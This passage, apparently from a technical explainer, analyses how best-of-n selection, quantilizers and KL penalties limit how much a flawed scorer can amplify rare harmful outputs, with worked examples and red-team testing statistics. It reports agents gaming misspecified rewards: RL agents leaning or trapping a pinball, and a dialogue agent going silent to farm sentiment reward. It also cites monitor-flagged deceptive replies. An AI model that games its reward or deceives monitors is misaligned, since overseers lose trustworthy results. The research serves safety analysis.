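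The evidence from practice is modest. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests a softer selection rule on models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. The rule considers 75 candidates per choice and spreads its probability over several high-scoring ones. Without any selection, the robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely. The better settings of the soft rule raised this by about 8 to 9 percentage points, but a very soft setting lost most of the gain. No single setting was best on every measure and for every kind of scorer error.

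If a soft rule of this kind gives each candidate a weight that rises exponentially with its score, a greatly overrated candidate can still take nearly all the weight, so the worst-case amplification factor stays close to the number of candidates. A random pick among the top k uses only ranks, so it never gives any candidate more than a 1/k chance.

### What happens when the scorer also misses benefits

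The cost bound assumes that everything the scorer omits is a cost. Carey studies what happens to the bound without that assumption. In his setup, the true value of an output is its score plus a *hidden reward*, which is positive if the scorer missed a benefit and negative if it missed a cost. The hidden reward is unknown, but its average under the base distribution is at least −k. Carey justifies this condition by arguing that a teacher who leaves something out of the instructions has to show it in the demonstrations. He then looks for the strategy with the best guaranteed value across all hidden rewards that meet the condition.

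Suppose first that no output has a hidden reward above some limit c. Then c minus the hidden reward is never negative, so selection multiplies its average by at most n. That average is at most c + k under the base distribution, so the average hidden reward after selection is at least −nk − (n−1)c. Carey states this guarantee for quantilizers, with 1/q in place of n, and the same algebra covers best-of-n. When c = 0, the guarantee reduces to Taylor's result, and the quantilizer then has the best guarantee of any strategy.

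The formula includes the term (n−1)c because harms and benefits that cancel under the base distribution can stop canceling after selection. Suppose every harmless disk-cleaning script also does $2 worth of good that the gigabyte count misses, perhaps through comments that help the next administrator. One script in a million deletes the backups and does $2 million of damage. Under the base distribution, the average hidden reward is therefore zero. After best-of-100, the damage averages $200 per request and the benefit is still $2, for a net loss of $198. The formula gives the same loss for k = 0, c = 2 and n = 100.

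If neither hidden benefits nor hidden costs are limited, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose a mediocre script, as rare as the destructive one, happens to close a security hole, preventing as much damage as the destructive script causes. Their effects cancel on average under the base distribution, however large the damage is. Best-of-100 with the gigabyte scorer makes the destructive script about 100 times as likely and practically never returns the one that closes the hole, so the expected loss grows in proportion to the damage, without limit.

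A smaller n doesn't solve this. Best-of-2 nearly doubles the probability of the top output and nearly eliminates the bottom one, which is enough for the same construction. Carey's proof covers every strategy except a single draw from the base distribution, which is the only one that keeps a guarantee. Any other strategy must choose some output more often than the base distribution does and another less often. An adversary can then put a huge cost on the first and a huge benefit on the second, sized to cancel under the base distribution.

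Carey also considers hidden rewards that have no upper limit but can't fall below −c, as when a script runs on a disposable server that costs $500 to replace. An agent can then search for the highest-scoring output and lose at most c, or imitate and lose at most k on average. No strategy guarantees more than the better of these two options, so a quantilizer has no advantage.

The bound on the probability of E holds in all of these cases, because the chance that a script deletes the backups can't be negative. Carey's counterexamples concern net value, which also falls when selection makes a rare benefit less likely, and the bound doesn't limit that loss. Expanding E to include every script that leaves the security hole open wouldn't help. Nearly all scripts leave it open, so p would be close to 1 and the bound would rule nothing out.

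For an ordinary request like a wedding letter, large hidden benefits are hard to imagine, so c = 0 is probably close enough. That assumption is much less plausible for decisions with wide consequences. MIRI reports Taylor's warning that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value.

### Carey's three experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a score that misrepresents what the designer wants. In Mountain Car, a car has to get from a valley to a finish line as fast as possible, but the score rewards being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot should move forward without falling, but the score measures how far it leans forward. In Video Pinball, the score is the game's own, but the player can collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer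 doesn't want.

The base distribution in each task came from human play. Carey had 901 recorded runs of Mountain Car, 3,835 of Hopper and 380 of Video Pinball. To build a quantilizer, he ranked the runs by score, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network to imitate them. His methods section gives values of q from 0.125 to 0.5, but he reports results for 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. At 0.01, the network has only about 9 runs of Mountain Car, 38 of Hopper and 4 of Video Pinball to learn from.

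He compared the quantilizers with a network that imitated all the human runs and with a reinforcement learning agent that learned by trial and error to maximize the score, without using the human runs.

The reinforcement learning agents gamed the score in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish line, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers had better true performance than the agents in every task, but the agents were easy to beat because nothing restrained them from behavior that no human player had shown.

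The quantilizers compared less favorably with imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than imitation, and those with larger q did about the same. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Hopper suited the method because the human runs that leaned forward also tended to move well, so ranking by the wrong score still selected better runs.

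The theory would have predicted a different order. Video Pinball is the only one of the three tasks where hidden reward has an upper limit, because the trick can only count against the player, so it is the only one with a guarantee. The results are still consistent with the theory, because the guarantee is a minimum that may lie well below what imitation achieves. For the same reason, they give little evidence about whether the guarantee is useful.

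The experiments also depart from the theory by using a network that imitates the top runs. As Carey notes, such a network only approximates the quantilizer's distribution. It may do things that none of those runs contained, so the limit of 1/q doesn't strictly apply to it. Running best-of-n at the time of use avoids this problem because it returns one of the actual drafts. A model trained to imitate best-of-n, like the one Sessa and colleagues describe, has the same problem and may amplify some outputs by more than n.

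## Why is a factor-of-n bound stronger than a limit on KL divergence?

Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback to train a model toward higher reward-model scores instead of selecting among its drafts. They usually add a penalty on KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence from the base model, which measures the average change in the model's probabilities. Training has no built-in cap like the factor of n, so this penalty has to keep harmful outputs rare. But the average change can stay small even if a rare harmful output becomes many times more likely. The factor-of-n bound is stronger because it limits the increase for every output.

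### An average and a maximum

To calculate the KL divergence of the selected distribution from the base distribution, take the logarithm of each output's amplification factor and average these logarithms, weighting each output by its probability after selection:

KL = Σ P(y) · log(P(y) / base(y))

KL divergence is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms. It averages the log ratios of outputs' probabilities after and before selection, and max-divergence is the largest of these log ratios. Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely, so its max-divergence is at most log n.

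In the earlier three-output model, best-of-2 amplifies the worst, middle and best outputs by factors of 0.3, 1.2 and 1.9. The KL divergence is the average log of these factors under best-of-2, which is 0.09·log 0.3 + 0.72·log 1.2 + 0.19·log 1.9, or about 0.14 nats. The max-divergence is the largest of the logs, log 1.9, or about 0.64 nats. An average is never larger than the maximum, so a limit on max-divergence also limits KL divergence. A limit on KL divergence doesn't limit max-divergence, because the average can be small even when the policy greatly amplifies an output that it seldom returns.

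### The KL divergence of best-of-n

For long replies, best-of-n amplifies an output at score quantile u by a factor of about n·u^(n−1), and the logarithm of that factor is log n + (n−1)·log u. The KL divergence is the average of this logarithm over the outputs that best-of-n returns. The returned output's quantile is the highest of n random points between 0 and 1, and its logarithm averages −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n−1)/n. For n = 100, that is 4.61 − 0.99, or about 3.6 nats.

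Beirami and colleagues list six earlier works that treated this formula as exact, including OpenAI's post on Goodhart's law and the overoptimization study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They prove that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is the earlier model with two equally likely outputs. Best-of-n can at most double the probability of either output, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.6 nats at n = 100 and keeps growing with n.

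The formula overestimates the KL divergence here because it treats every point between 0 and 1 as a separate output with its own amplification factor. A common output covers a long segment of that range but has a single factor, the average over the segment, and this averaging lowers the KL divergence. If no output has a base probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n−1)δ. At n = 100 and δ = 10^−9, the error is under 0.00002 nats. For a question with one dominant answer, such as the capital of France, the formula is already much too high at n = 20. Earlier comparisons therefore erred on the cautious side by overstating the KL divergence of best-of-n.

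### Rare harm under the same KL budget

Consider a policy that returns a harmful output with probability x and otherwise answers just as the base model would when it avoids harm. The policy amplifies every output in E by x/p and every other output by (1−x)/(1−p). Averaging the two logarithms gives the two-outcome formula:

KL = x·log(x/p) + (1−x)·log((1−x)/(1−p))

No policy that gives E probability x has a smaller KL divergence, so the formula shows how much harm a given KL limit permits.

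Suppose p is one in a billion. Best-of-100 can raise it to at most one in 10 million. A KL limit of 3.6 nats, the divergence of best-of-100, instead allows x to be as high as 0.198. A policy at that limit returns a harmful output on about one request in five, an amplification factor of 198 million. The first term of the formula is 0.198 × 19.1, or about 3.8, and the second is about −0.2, which gives 3.6. KL divergence allows such a large increase because it averages the logarithm of the amplification factor, which is only 19.1 for harmful outputs, and those outputs get only a fifth of the weight in the average.

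| Base probability of E | Highest probability after best-of-100 | Highest probability with KL of 3.6 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−3 | 9.5% | 62% |
| 10^−6 | 10^−4 | 31% |
| 10^−9 | 10^−7 | 20% |
| 10^−12 | 10^−10 | 15% |
| 10^−100 | 10^−98 | 1.6% |

If the base model becomes a thousand times less likely to produce a harmful output, the factor-of-n bound for best-of-100 also falls by a factor of a thousand. Under a KL limit, the worst case falls only roughly in proportion to 1/log(1/p), where p is the base model's probability of a harmful output, so the same improvement helps little. To guarantee a rate of at most one in 10 million at p = 10^−9 with a KL limit alone, a developer would have to set the limit at about 0.00000036 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, which relates KL divergence to differences in probability, a policy that close to the base model would answer differently from it on fewer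 than one request in 2,000. Such a limit would also prevent nearly all useful training.

A perfect optimizer would also arrive at the one-in-five policy if the scorer gave the harmful outputs higher scores. For a given KL limit, the policy with the highest average score multiplies each output's base probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the total to 1, where a smaller β means a looser limit. If the scorer gives every output in E a 1 and every other output a 0, this *tilted distribution* is the one-in-five policy. Actual training may not reach it, because reinforcement learning learns from outputs that the model produces, and a model will rarely produce something with a probability of one in a billion. Training might still reach such an output through similar ones that are less rare, and the KL limit would not prevent this.

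A limit on KL divergence, which is an average, can also rank two selection methods in the opposite order from a limit on the worst case. Beirami and colleagues analyze a program that keeps drawing drafts until one reaches a fixed score threshold. If a fraction w of drafts pass, the program is a w-quantilizer, so its KL divergence and max-divergence both equal log(1/w). At a KL divergence of 3.6 nats, its average score quantile is 0.987, below the 0.990 of best-of-100. If amplification is instead capped at a factor of 100, the quantilizer averages 0.995 and beats best-of-100, as Taylor's optimality theorem requires.

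### Reward errors with heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL limit can fail even when it is very tight. The paper models the reward as true value plus error. If the reward has a *heavy tail*, meaning that extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If the heavy tail comes from the error, such a policy may be no more useful than the base model, an outcome the paper calls catastrophic Goodhart.

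The proof raises the probability of rewards above a threshold t to c/t, for a constant c, and then lets t grow. Suppose the chance that a draw's reward exceeds t is 1/t³, so that the average reward is 1.5. A reward above 1,000 then has a base probability of one in a billion. Raising that probability to 1% lifts the average reward to about 16.5, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. If t is a million instead, raising the probability from 10^−18 to 10^−5 gives the same average with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. Because the reward grows faster than the logarithm of its rarity, the policy can get high rewards less and less often and keep the same average while the divergence shrinks.

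The amplification factors in these two cases are 10 million and 10 trillion, and they keep growing as t increases. A cap on the factor rules out this construction. With a cap of 100, no policy can raise the average reward in this example above about 7.

Another of their results does apply to best-of-n. Suppose we keep only outputs whose reward exceeds a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the error in the reward is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the threshold rises, the average true value of the kept outputs approaches that of the base model. This happens because the highest rewards come from the largest errors, which are unrelated to quality. Best-of-n with a large n should have the same problem, since it also selects the highest-scoring outputs. The factor-of-n bound would still limit the harm, but the extra drafts would not improve average quality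 over the base model.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one small and one medium-sized. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the medium-sized one also scored 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result for the medium-sized model on random tokens. The researchers also ran an adversarial search for high-scoring token sequences. Producing the best sequence 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02, so it is not an efficient way around a KL limit. But the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences.

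Light-tailed errors are reassuring only if they are also independent of true value, and the paper says they probably aren't. In one of its examples, the scorer makes errors only on answers of middling quality. The errors average zero and have light tails, but as the threshold rises, the highest scores go to mediocre answers that the scorer overrated. The paper gives this kind of dependence as the cause of the fall in true quality that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured.

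### A base model that imitates people

Limits on the distance from a base model are only as good as the base model. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies base models that predict what a trusted person would do. Training makes these models give high probability to things the person does, but they can still give a little probability to things the person would never do.

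Suppose a human administrator never deletes backups, and a model trained to imitate her deletes them in one script out of a million. The model is very close to her by the measure used in training. A policy identical to the model has zero KL divergence from the model but infinite KL divergence from the administrator, because it sometimes does what she never does. So a small KL divergence between policy and model, and another between model and person, don't guarantee a small one between policy and person. Best-of-n has the same problem, because its bound limits amplification relative to the model but not relative to the person.

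Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian predictor, which weighs every computable hypothesis about the administrator and gives simpler hypotheses more weight. One hypothesis is that the administrator behaves normally until some event that has never happened before, such as the first request of a new decade, and from then on does whatever earns the highest score. No past data can refute it. If describing the switch takes Δ extra bits, the predictor gives this hypothesis at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the same hypothesis without the switch. An agent can then wait for the event and switch to near-optimal scoring, while its total KL divergence from the predictor stays at most about Δ bits. Collecting more human data raises this limit extremely slowly, because events that are simple to describe keep happening for the first time.

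Selection can exploit the same hypothesis, but much less. A 30-bit switch has a base probability of about one in a billion. A single best-of-100 selection among complete runs of the agent would return it at most once in 10 million, while the table above gives 20% for a policy with the same KL divergence. The theorem also assumes a predictor that no computer can run, so experiments are needed to tell how relevant it is to current models.

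Cohen and colleagues had Mixtral, an open language model, write the student's side of a conversation and trained a copy of it to play the teacher. The teacher was rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies, and its total KL divergence from Mixtral over a 256-token conversation was limited to 10 or 20 nats. The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty exchange counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward, and shorter turns let more of them fit in the conversation. Most of the allowed KL divergence was used on the first few silences. After that, the base model also predicted silence, so continuing added almost no divergence. The 20-nat agent could keep this up, and the 10-nat agent had moderate success. GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as a judge, preferred the base model's transcripts to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

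Empty replies were at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total budget, although the KL divergence per token was lower. The paper recommends that developers track the total KL divergence of a conversation instead of the average per token.

These budgets allow far more optimization than ordinary best-of-n, which reaches a KL divergence of 10 nats at about 60,000 drafts and 20 nats at about 1.3 billion. The experiment shows that a trained agent can find a simple pattern and stick to it, but it doesn't show that selecting among 100 drafts would have the same effect.

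A limit on KL divergence is still better than some alternatives, such as a limit on total variation distance, which measures how much probability a policy moves. Under a total variation limit of 1%, an agent could move 1% of its probability from ordinary actions to one that the base model never takes. Any finite KL limit would keep the probability of that action at zero.

The proposed remedy is to use a *pessimistic* imitator as the base model. It keeps every hypothesis about the trusted person that is still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities sum to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a human for help. If the true description of the person is among the plausible hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. A KL limit relative to the imitator is then also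 a limit relative to the person. With best-of-n, a selected output would also be at most n times as likely as it is under the trusted person. But nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it.

### Other guarantees on the largest factor

Several methods besides best-of-n and quantilizers limit the largest amplification factor. One is *soft best-of-n*, which draws n outputs and picks one at random, with weights of e^(score/λ). *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that as n grows, the distribution of the returned output approaches the tilted distribution, which has the highest average score for its KL divergence. The paper's formula for the returned output also implies that the amplification factor is at most n at any temperature λ, because an output's weight is at most the total weight of the batch.

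The cap makes a large difference when n is far below 1/p. Suppose one output with a base probability of one in a billion scores 1 and everything else scores 0. At λ = 0.0517, the tilted distribution returns that output about 20% of the time, while soft best-of-100 returns it at most once in 10 million. Soft best-of-n would need on the order of a billion drafts to reach a similar probability. Falling short of the tilted distribution is a defect when the high-scoring output is an ordinary answer, but it protects against rare harmful outputs.

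Another version of the bound comes from work on copyright. Under U.S. law, someone claiming infringement must show that the defendant had access to the work and that the copy is substantially similar. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) therefore compares a model with a "safe" one trained without the work. A model is *k-near access-free* if its divergence from the safe model is at most k bits for every prompt and every protected work. When the measure is max-divergence, any set of outputs is at most 2^k times as likely as under the safe model. Unless the prompt already contains the text, a model that has never seen a page of it will almost never reproduce that page, so 2^k times that probability is still tiny.

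To build such a model, they split the training data in two, so that each protected work appears in only one half, and train a model on each half. The combined model gives each output a probability proportional to the smaller of the two models' probabilities. Suppose that half the time, each model recites a work memorized from its own data, and that the two otherwise behave alike. The combined model then never recites either work, and it amplifies no output by more than a factor of 2 relative to either model. A second algorithm, which is easier to run, draws drafts from any ordinary model and rejects those that are more than 2^k times as likely under that model as under at least one of the two models trained on the halves. If it accepts a share ν of drafts, it amplifies no output by more than a factor of 2^k/ν relative to either of those two.

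Vyas and colleagues also derive a similar bound from KL divergence, provided that the logarithm of the amplification factor usually stays close to its average. The bound adds the probability that the logarithm strays from its average to the chance of copying. For the one-in-five policy, the average is 3.6 nats, but the logarithm is 19.1 on a fifth of requests, so the bound adds about 20% and gives no protection.

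A cap on the factor also has limits here. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that near access-free models can still enable verbatim copying. The guarantee covers one prompt at a time, so a user may get around it with many prompts. It also doesn't cover prompts that draw on the work's unprotected ideas, even a single one.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives an algorithm that works without knowing which models are safe. It takes k models, assumes that at least s of them are safe, and runs for up to R rounds. In each round it draws an output from a randomly chosen model. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the k models give that output, divided by the average of all k probabilities. If it accepts nothing in R rounds, it gives no answer. The probability of any harmful event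 is then at most R times its average probability under the s safest models.

The proof shows that the algorithm's output has the same distribution as if someone drew R outputs from the safe models and let the unsafe models choose which to return, or whether to return any. Consensus sampling is therefore equivalent to best-of-R with a hostile scorer that may also decline to answer, so R plays the same role as n. This scorer has only R + 1 choices, so it can pass on at most log₂(R + 1) bits of secret information. Similarly, the choice among 100 drafts carries at most about 6.6 bits.

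The paper tests consensus sampling on images from three sources, one of which hid a made-up credit card number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would return one of these pictures a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none in 30 prompts, and the share of prompts where it gave no answer fell from 37% at R = 1 to zero at R = 4. The paper describes this as a sanity check. With only 30 prompts, the result is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 12%, and the hostile source was easy to catch.

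The algorithm can answer reliably only if the safe models give enough probability to the same replies, which is an obstacle for long texts. If two safe models out of three share 20% of their probability, the algorithm fails to answer with probability at most 0.9^R. But two harmless language models may give almost no probability to the same long replies, in which case the algorithm nearly always returns nothing. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that tracks acceptance probabilities after failed draws and excludes models it identifies as unsafe for the task.

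## What does the bound guarantee when the base probability is unknown?

When the base probability p is unknown, the factor-of-n bound gives only a *relative guarantee* that best-of-n selection makes harm at most n times as likely as it is in a single sample. An *absolute guarantee*, that the probability of harm is at most np, requires a value for p. Consensus sampling has the same limitation, because it bounds harm by a multiple of its average probability under the safest models, which must also be known.

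Best-of-1,000 selection makes a harmful output at most 1,000 times as likely, whatever its base probability p. That caps its probability at one in a billion if p is one in a trillion, but if p is one in a thousand the cap is 1, which rules nothing out. Wachi and colleagues make a similar distinction for their safety filter. They call the share of unsafe answers that get past the filter *contamination* and the increase from ranking *amplification*, and point out that limiting amplification can't fix contamination.

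### Returning one draft or releasing all of them

The strongest claim we can make without knowing p is that returning one selected output is no more likely to do harm than releasing all n drafts.

Suppose a program has drawn 100 disk-cleaning scripts. It could run the highest-scoring one on a single server, or run each of the 100 on a different server. The selected script is one of the 100, so if it deletes backups, running all 100 would also delete backups on at least one server. As in the proof of the bound, this holds for any scorer and any dependence between the drafts. If no draft has a negative hidden cost, the selected script's hidden cost in dollars is also at most the total for all 100.

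Best-of-100 on a million requests therefore causes no more expected harm than the base model on 100 million requests. Anyone who would accept the base model at n times the volume should accept best-of-n at the original volume. Developers have to consider volume anyway. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that in many cases harmful outputs are rare under a "safe" model but would still occur at the scale of deployment.

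The argument works for someone concerned with total harm, but not for someone who weighs harm against benefit, because 100 million answers also help many more people than a million. In the earlier example, the expected hidden cost was $2.05 per draw. If each answer is worth $10, the company gains $7.95 per request from the base model and would want to serve 100 times as many. With best-of-100, the expected hidden cost could be as high as $205 per answer, and a better script is unlikely to be worth that much.

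The comparison also leaves out who bears the risk. Serving 100 times as many requests spreads the harm over more customers, while best-of-100 selection can multiply each existing customer's risk by up to 100. It could raise a customer's chance of losing her backups from one in a million to as much as one in 10,000, and accepting the first risk doesn't mean she has accepted the second.

### What a clean test adds

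A developer can get an absolute guarantee by testing the base model. If the base probability is p, then m independent draws contain no harmful output with probability (1 − p)^m. This is below 5% whenever p is above about 3/m, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After m clean draws, the developer can say with 95% confidence that p is at most 3/m, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. By the factor-of-n bound, the probability of harm after selection is then at most 3n/m, with the same confidence.

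A million draws with no harmful output put the base probability p at no more than three in a million, so the probability of a harmful output from best-of-1,000 could still be as high as 0.3%. To lower that 0.3% limit to one in a million, the developer needs three billion draws with no harmful output.

The table gives the limit on harm after selection for several test sizes. It uses the exact ceiling for independent draws, 1 − 0.05^(n/m).

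| Clean test draws | Single draw | Best-of-10 | Best-of-100 | Best-of-1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | 5.6% | 44% | 99.7% |
| 2,800 | 0.11% | 1.1% | 10% | 66% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 0.003% | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 3 billion | 10^−9 | 10^−8 | 10^−7 | 10^−6 |

The first three rows use the sizes of real tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule of three to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, and gets the 0.57% in the first row. A model that produces a harmful output once in a thousand draws would pass a 520-request test 59% of the time, yet best-of-1,000 could return a harmful output from it on up to 63% of requests.

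The other two sizes come from *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* by Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), who warn that "zero is not a rate". One study they cite found no misgrading by a version of OpenAI's o4-mini in 2,800 runs. Another test, for OpenAI's o1, covered 100,000 prompts, and a monitor flagged 0.17% of the replies as deceptive. If every flagged reply were actually harmful, best-of-100 could return a harmful reply on up to 16% of requests.

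A test can still give a useful bound if it finds a harmful output. One harmful output among m draws raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so a million draws with one harmful output would give a bound of about 0.47% for best-of-1,000.

Kaur also derives how many draws a test needs from how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator starts from even odds and considers deploying an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. This regulator needs 915 draws with no harmful outputs to accept the test as evidence that the harm rate is 0.5% and not 1%. With best-of-100, a 1% harm rate after selection can come from a base rate of one in 10,000, and distinguishing that from a base rate half as large takes 92,097 draws with no harmful outputs. With best-of-1,000, it takes about 921,000, far more than the 100,000 that Kaur treats as feasible.

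These figures assume independent draws from the prompts that users will send. Since the factor-of-n bound also holds for averages over prompts, testing one reply to each of many prompts sampled from real traffic is enough. Several replies to one prompt, or replies to near-copies of it, give less information. In one of Kaur's examples, prompts come in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, so the test is equivalent to only about 29% as many independent draws. A million draws with no harmful output would then limit the probability of a harmful output from best-of-1,000 to about 1% instead of 0.3%.

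Published test results can also omit the rate of harm per response, which is the p in the bound. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an older model, reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts, but the testers had sampled five responses per prompt. As Kaur notes, readers can't recover the rate per response from those numbers.

Finding no harmful outputs on one set of prompts doesn't limit the harm on a different set, unless there is reason to think the model behaves similarly on both. Kaur compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. A test also covers only the kinds of harm that the tester can recognize, whereas the relative guarantee covers every kind.

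### Testing the selected outputs instead

A developer could instead test the selected outputs directly. To show with 95% confidence that best-of-1,000 returns a harmful output at most once in a million requests, the developer needs three million selected outputs, none of them harmful. Each one takes 1,000 draws, so the total is again three billion. For any limit r on the rate of harmful selected outputs, testing the base model and testing the selected outputs both take 3n/r draws.

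The base-model test gives more information from those draws. Suppose all three billion drafts are clean, and divide them into three million batches of 1,000. Any scorer would have returned a clean output from every batch, so a clean base-model test is also a clean test of selection with every possible scorer. It also gives tighter limits for smaller values of n, such as one in 100 million for best-of-10.

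A test of selected outputs covers one scorer at one value of n and doesn't carry over even to a smaller n. Selection amplifies a harmful output at score quantile 0.99 by a factor of 37 at n = 100 but makes it more than 20 times rarer at n = 1,000, so a developer who tested only best-of-1,000 could miss it.

In an experiment by Wachi and colleagues, the choice of scorer determined whether best-of-n selection raised or lowered the rate of unsafe answers. They drew 256 replies from an open language model to each of 714 harmful requests, discarded those that a safety filter rejected, and had a separate classifier judge the rest. With a single draw, 9.1% of the returned answers were unsafe. Best-of-256 raised this to 13.4% with one reward model and lowered it to 6.8% with another, although both ranked the same replies. Testing only with the second reward model would therefore have missed the increase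 that occurred with the first.

Testing the selected outputs requires judging three million outputs for harm instead of three billion, and judging an output carefully may take far more work than drawing one. This test can also pass when the base-model test fails. If one script in a million deletes the backups and the scorer always ranks such scripts last, three billion drafts will include about 3,000 of them, but practically none will reach a user. A developer who is committed to one scorer and one n may reasonably prefer to test the selected outputs, but has to repeat the test after every change to either.

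### Averaging over an uncertain p

The rule of three gives a pessimistic value of p, which isn't always the right one for a decision. Winkler, Smith and Fryback give a medical example in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (2002). Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening program that had given about 13,000 correct negative results and no false positives. The chance that she had the disorder was 1.8% if they used the rule-of-three limit as the false-positive rate. It was 5.3%, about three times as high, if they used the average of the rates they considered possible, weighted by plausibility.

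For someone who is unsure about the base probability p, the chance that the next draw is harmful is the average of p over their beliefs. Best-of-n selection can raise this chance to at most n times that average.

Suppose a developer thinks that p lies between 10^−12 and 10^−3 and spreads probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that each factor of ten gets one ninth of the probability. The median value of p is then about 3 × 10^−8, and with n = 1,000 the bound np is about 3 × 10^−5, or one in 30,000. But the average of np is about 4.8%, or 3.8% with the exact ceiling, which is more than a thousand times the median bound.

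The highest of the nine orders of magnitude, from 10^−4 to 10^−3, contributes 90% of this average. Extending the range down to 10^−20 would lower the average only from 4.8% to 2.6%, while cutting the top of the range from 10^−3 to 10^−4 would lower it to 0.5%. Evidence against the larger values of p therefore matters much more than arguments that p might be extremely small.

Testing provides that kind of evidence. After 2,800 clean draws, the developer's average for np falls from 4.8% to about 1.8%. After a million, it falls to about 0.008%, because values of p above a few in a million are then very unlikely. This average is about 40 times lower than the 0.3% from the rule of three.

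The figure of 0.008% depends on the starting belief. Someone who initially considered every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely would arrive at 0.1% after the same million draws. Winkler and colleagues find the same sensitivity in a trial of a contrast agent, which radiologists give to patients before a scan. None of 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%. A starting belief based on an older agent's known risk of 0.15% gives an average risk of 0.022%. They conclude that people should choose the starting belief carefully, from everything they know, because even supposedly neutral choices give different estimates after a result of zero.

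Developers know less about a new language model's rarest outputs than radiologists know about contrast agents. Reichherzer and colleagues can estimate failure rates down to about one in 100,000 from around 1,000 labeled runs by first making the failure common. But for the bound to guarantee a rate of at most one in a million under best-of-1,000, the base probability p must be at most one in a billion, far below that range.

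### Choosing n from a limit on risk

If the highest acceptable probability of harm per answer is r, then n should be at most r divided by the average p. A developer who found no harmful outputs in m test samples and doesn't want to assume a prior over p can instead use n up to rm/3.

With r at one in 10,000 and the belief described above, the limit on n for the untested model is 2. Mistakenly using the median p would give a limit of about 3,000. After a million clean draws, the limit rises to about 1,300 using the average p and to 33 using the rule of three. The limit of 33 doesn't depend on anyone's starting belief, which is a good reason to prefer it when several parties have to agree.

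These are upper limits on n, and a developer may have little reason to go near them. Beirami and colleagues prove that the earlier win rate of n/(n+1) against a single fresh draw is the most that selection can achieve. That rate is 67% for n = 2, 97.1% for n = 33 and 99.9% for n = 1,300. Going from 33 to 1,300 drafts adds less than three percentage points to the maximum win rate but raises the bound on the probability of a harmful output by a factor of about 40.

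The average quality of the answers also grows slowly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) considers drafts whose true quality follows a normal distribution. Even with a perfect scorer, the average gain grows only roughly in proportion to the square root of 2 log n. The best of 10 drafts is on average 1.5 standard deviations above a typical one, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above, while each tenfold increase in n multiplies the ceiling on harm by ten.

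Drafts of a wedding letter may differ in roughly this way, but drafts of a difficult proof don't. If the model finds a correct proof once in 1,000 draws, the chance of getting at least one is 9.5% with 100 drafts and 63% with 1,000. For such proofs, the gain grows almost as fast as the risk, so a large n may be worthwhile if a reliable checker is available.

When both the benefit and the harm have dollar values, the best n follows from the two formulas. Suppose a script at the top of the ranking is worth $50 more than one at the bottom, with the value rising evenly in between, and deleting the backups costs $2 million. The expected hidden cost of a draw is the probability that it deletes the backups times $2 million. The answer from best-of-n is worth about 50n/(n+1) dollars, minus at most n times that hidden cost. If we subtract the full n times, the result is largest when n + 1 equals the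 square root of $50 divided by the hidden cost.

After a million clean draws, the developer's average p is about 7.6 × 10^−8, so the hidden cost is about 15 cents per draw and the best n is 17, far below the 1,300 that the risk limit allowed. Because the best n depends on the square root of the average p, a hundredfold error in that average changes the best n only about tenfold. Before any testing, the hidden cost is about $97 per draw, and the company shouldn't run even one script from the model unchecked.

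### Is the relative guarantee worth anything without p?

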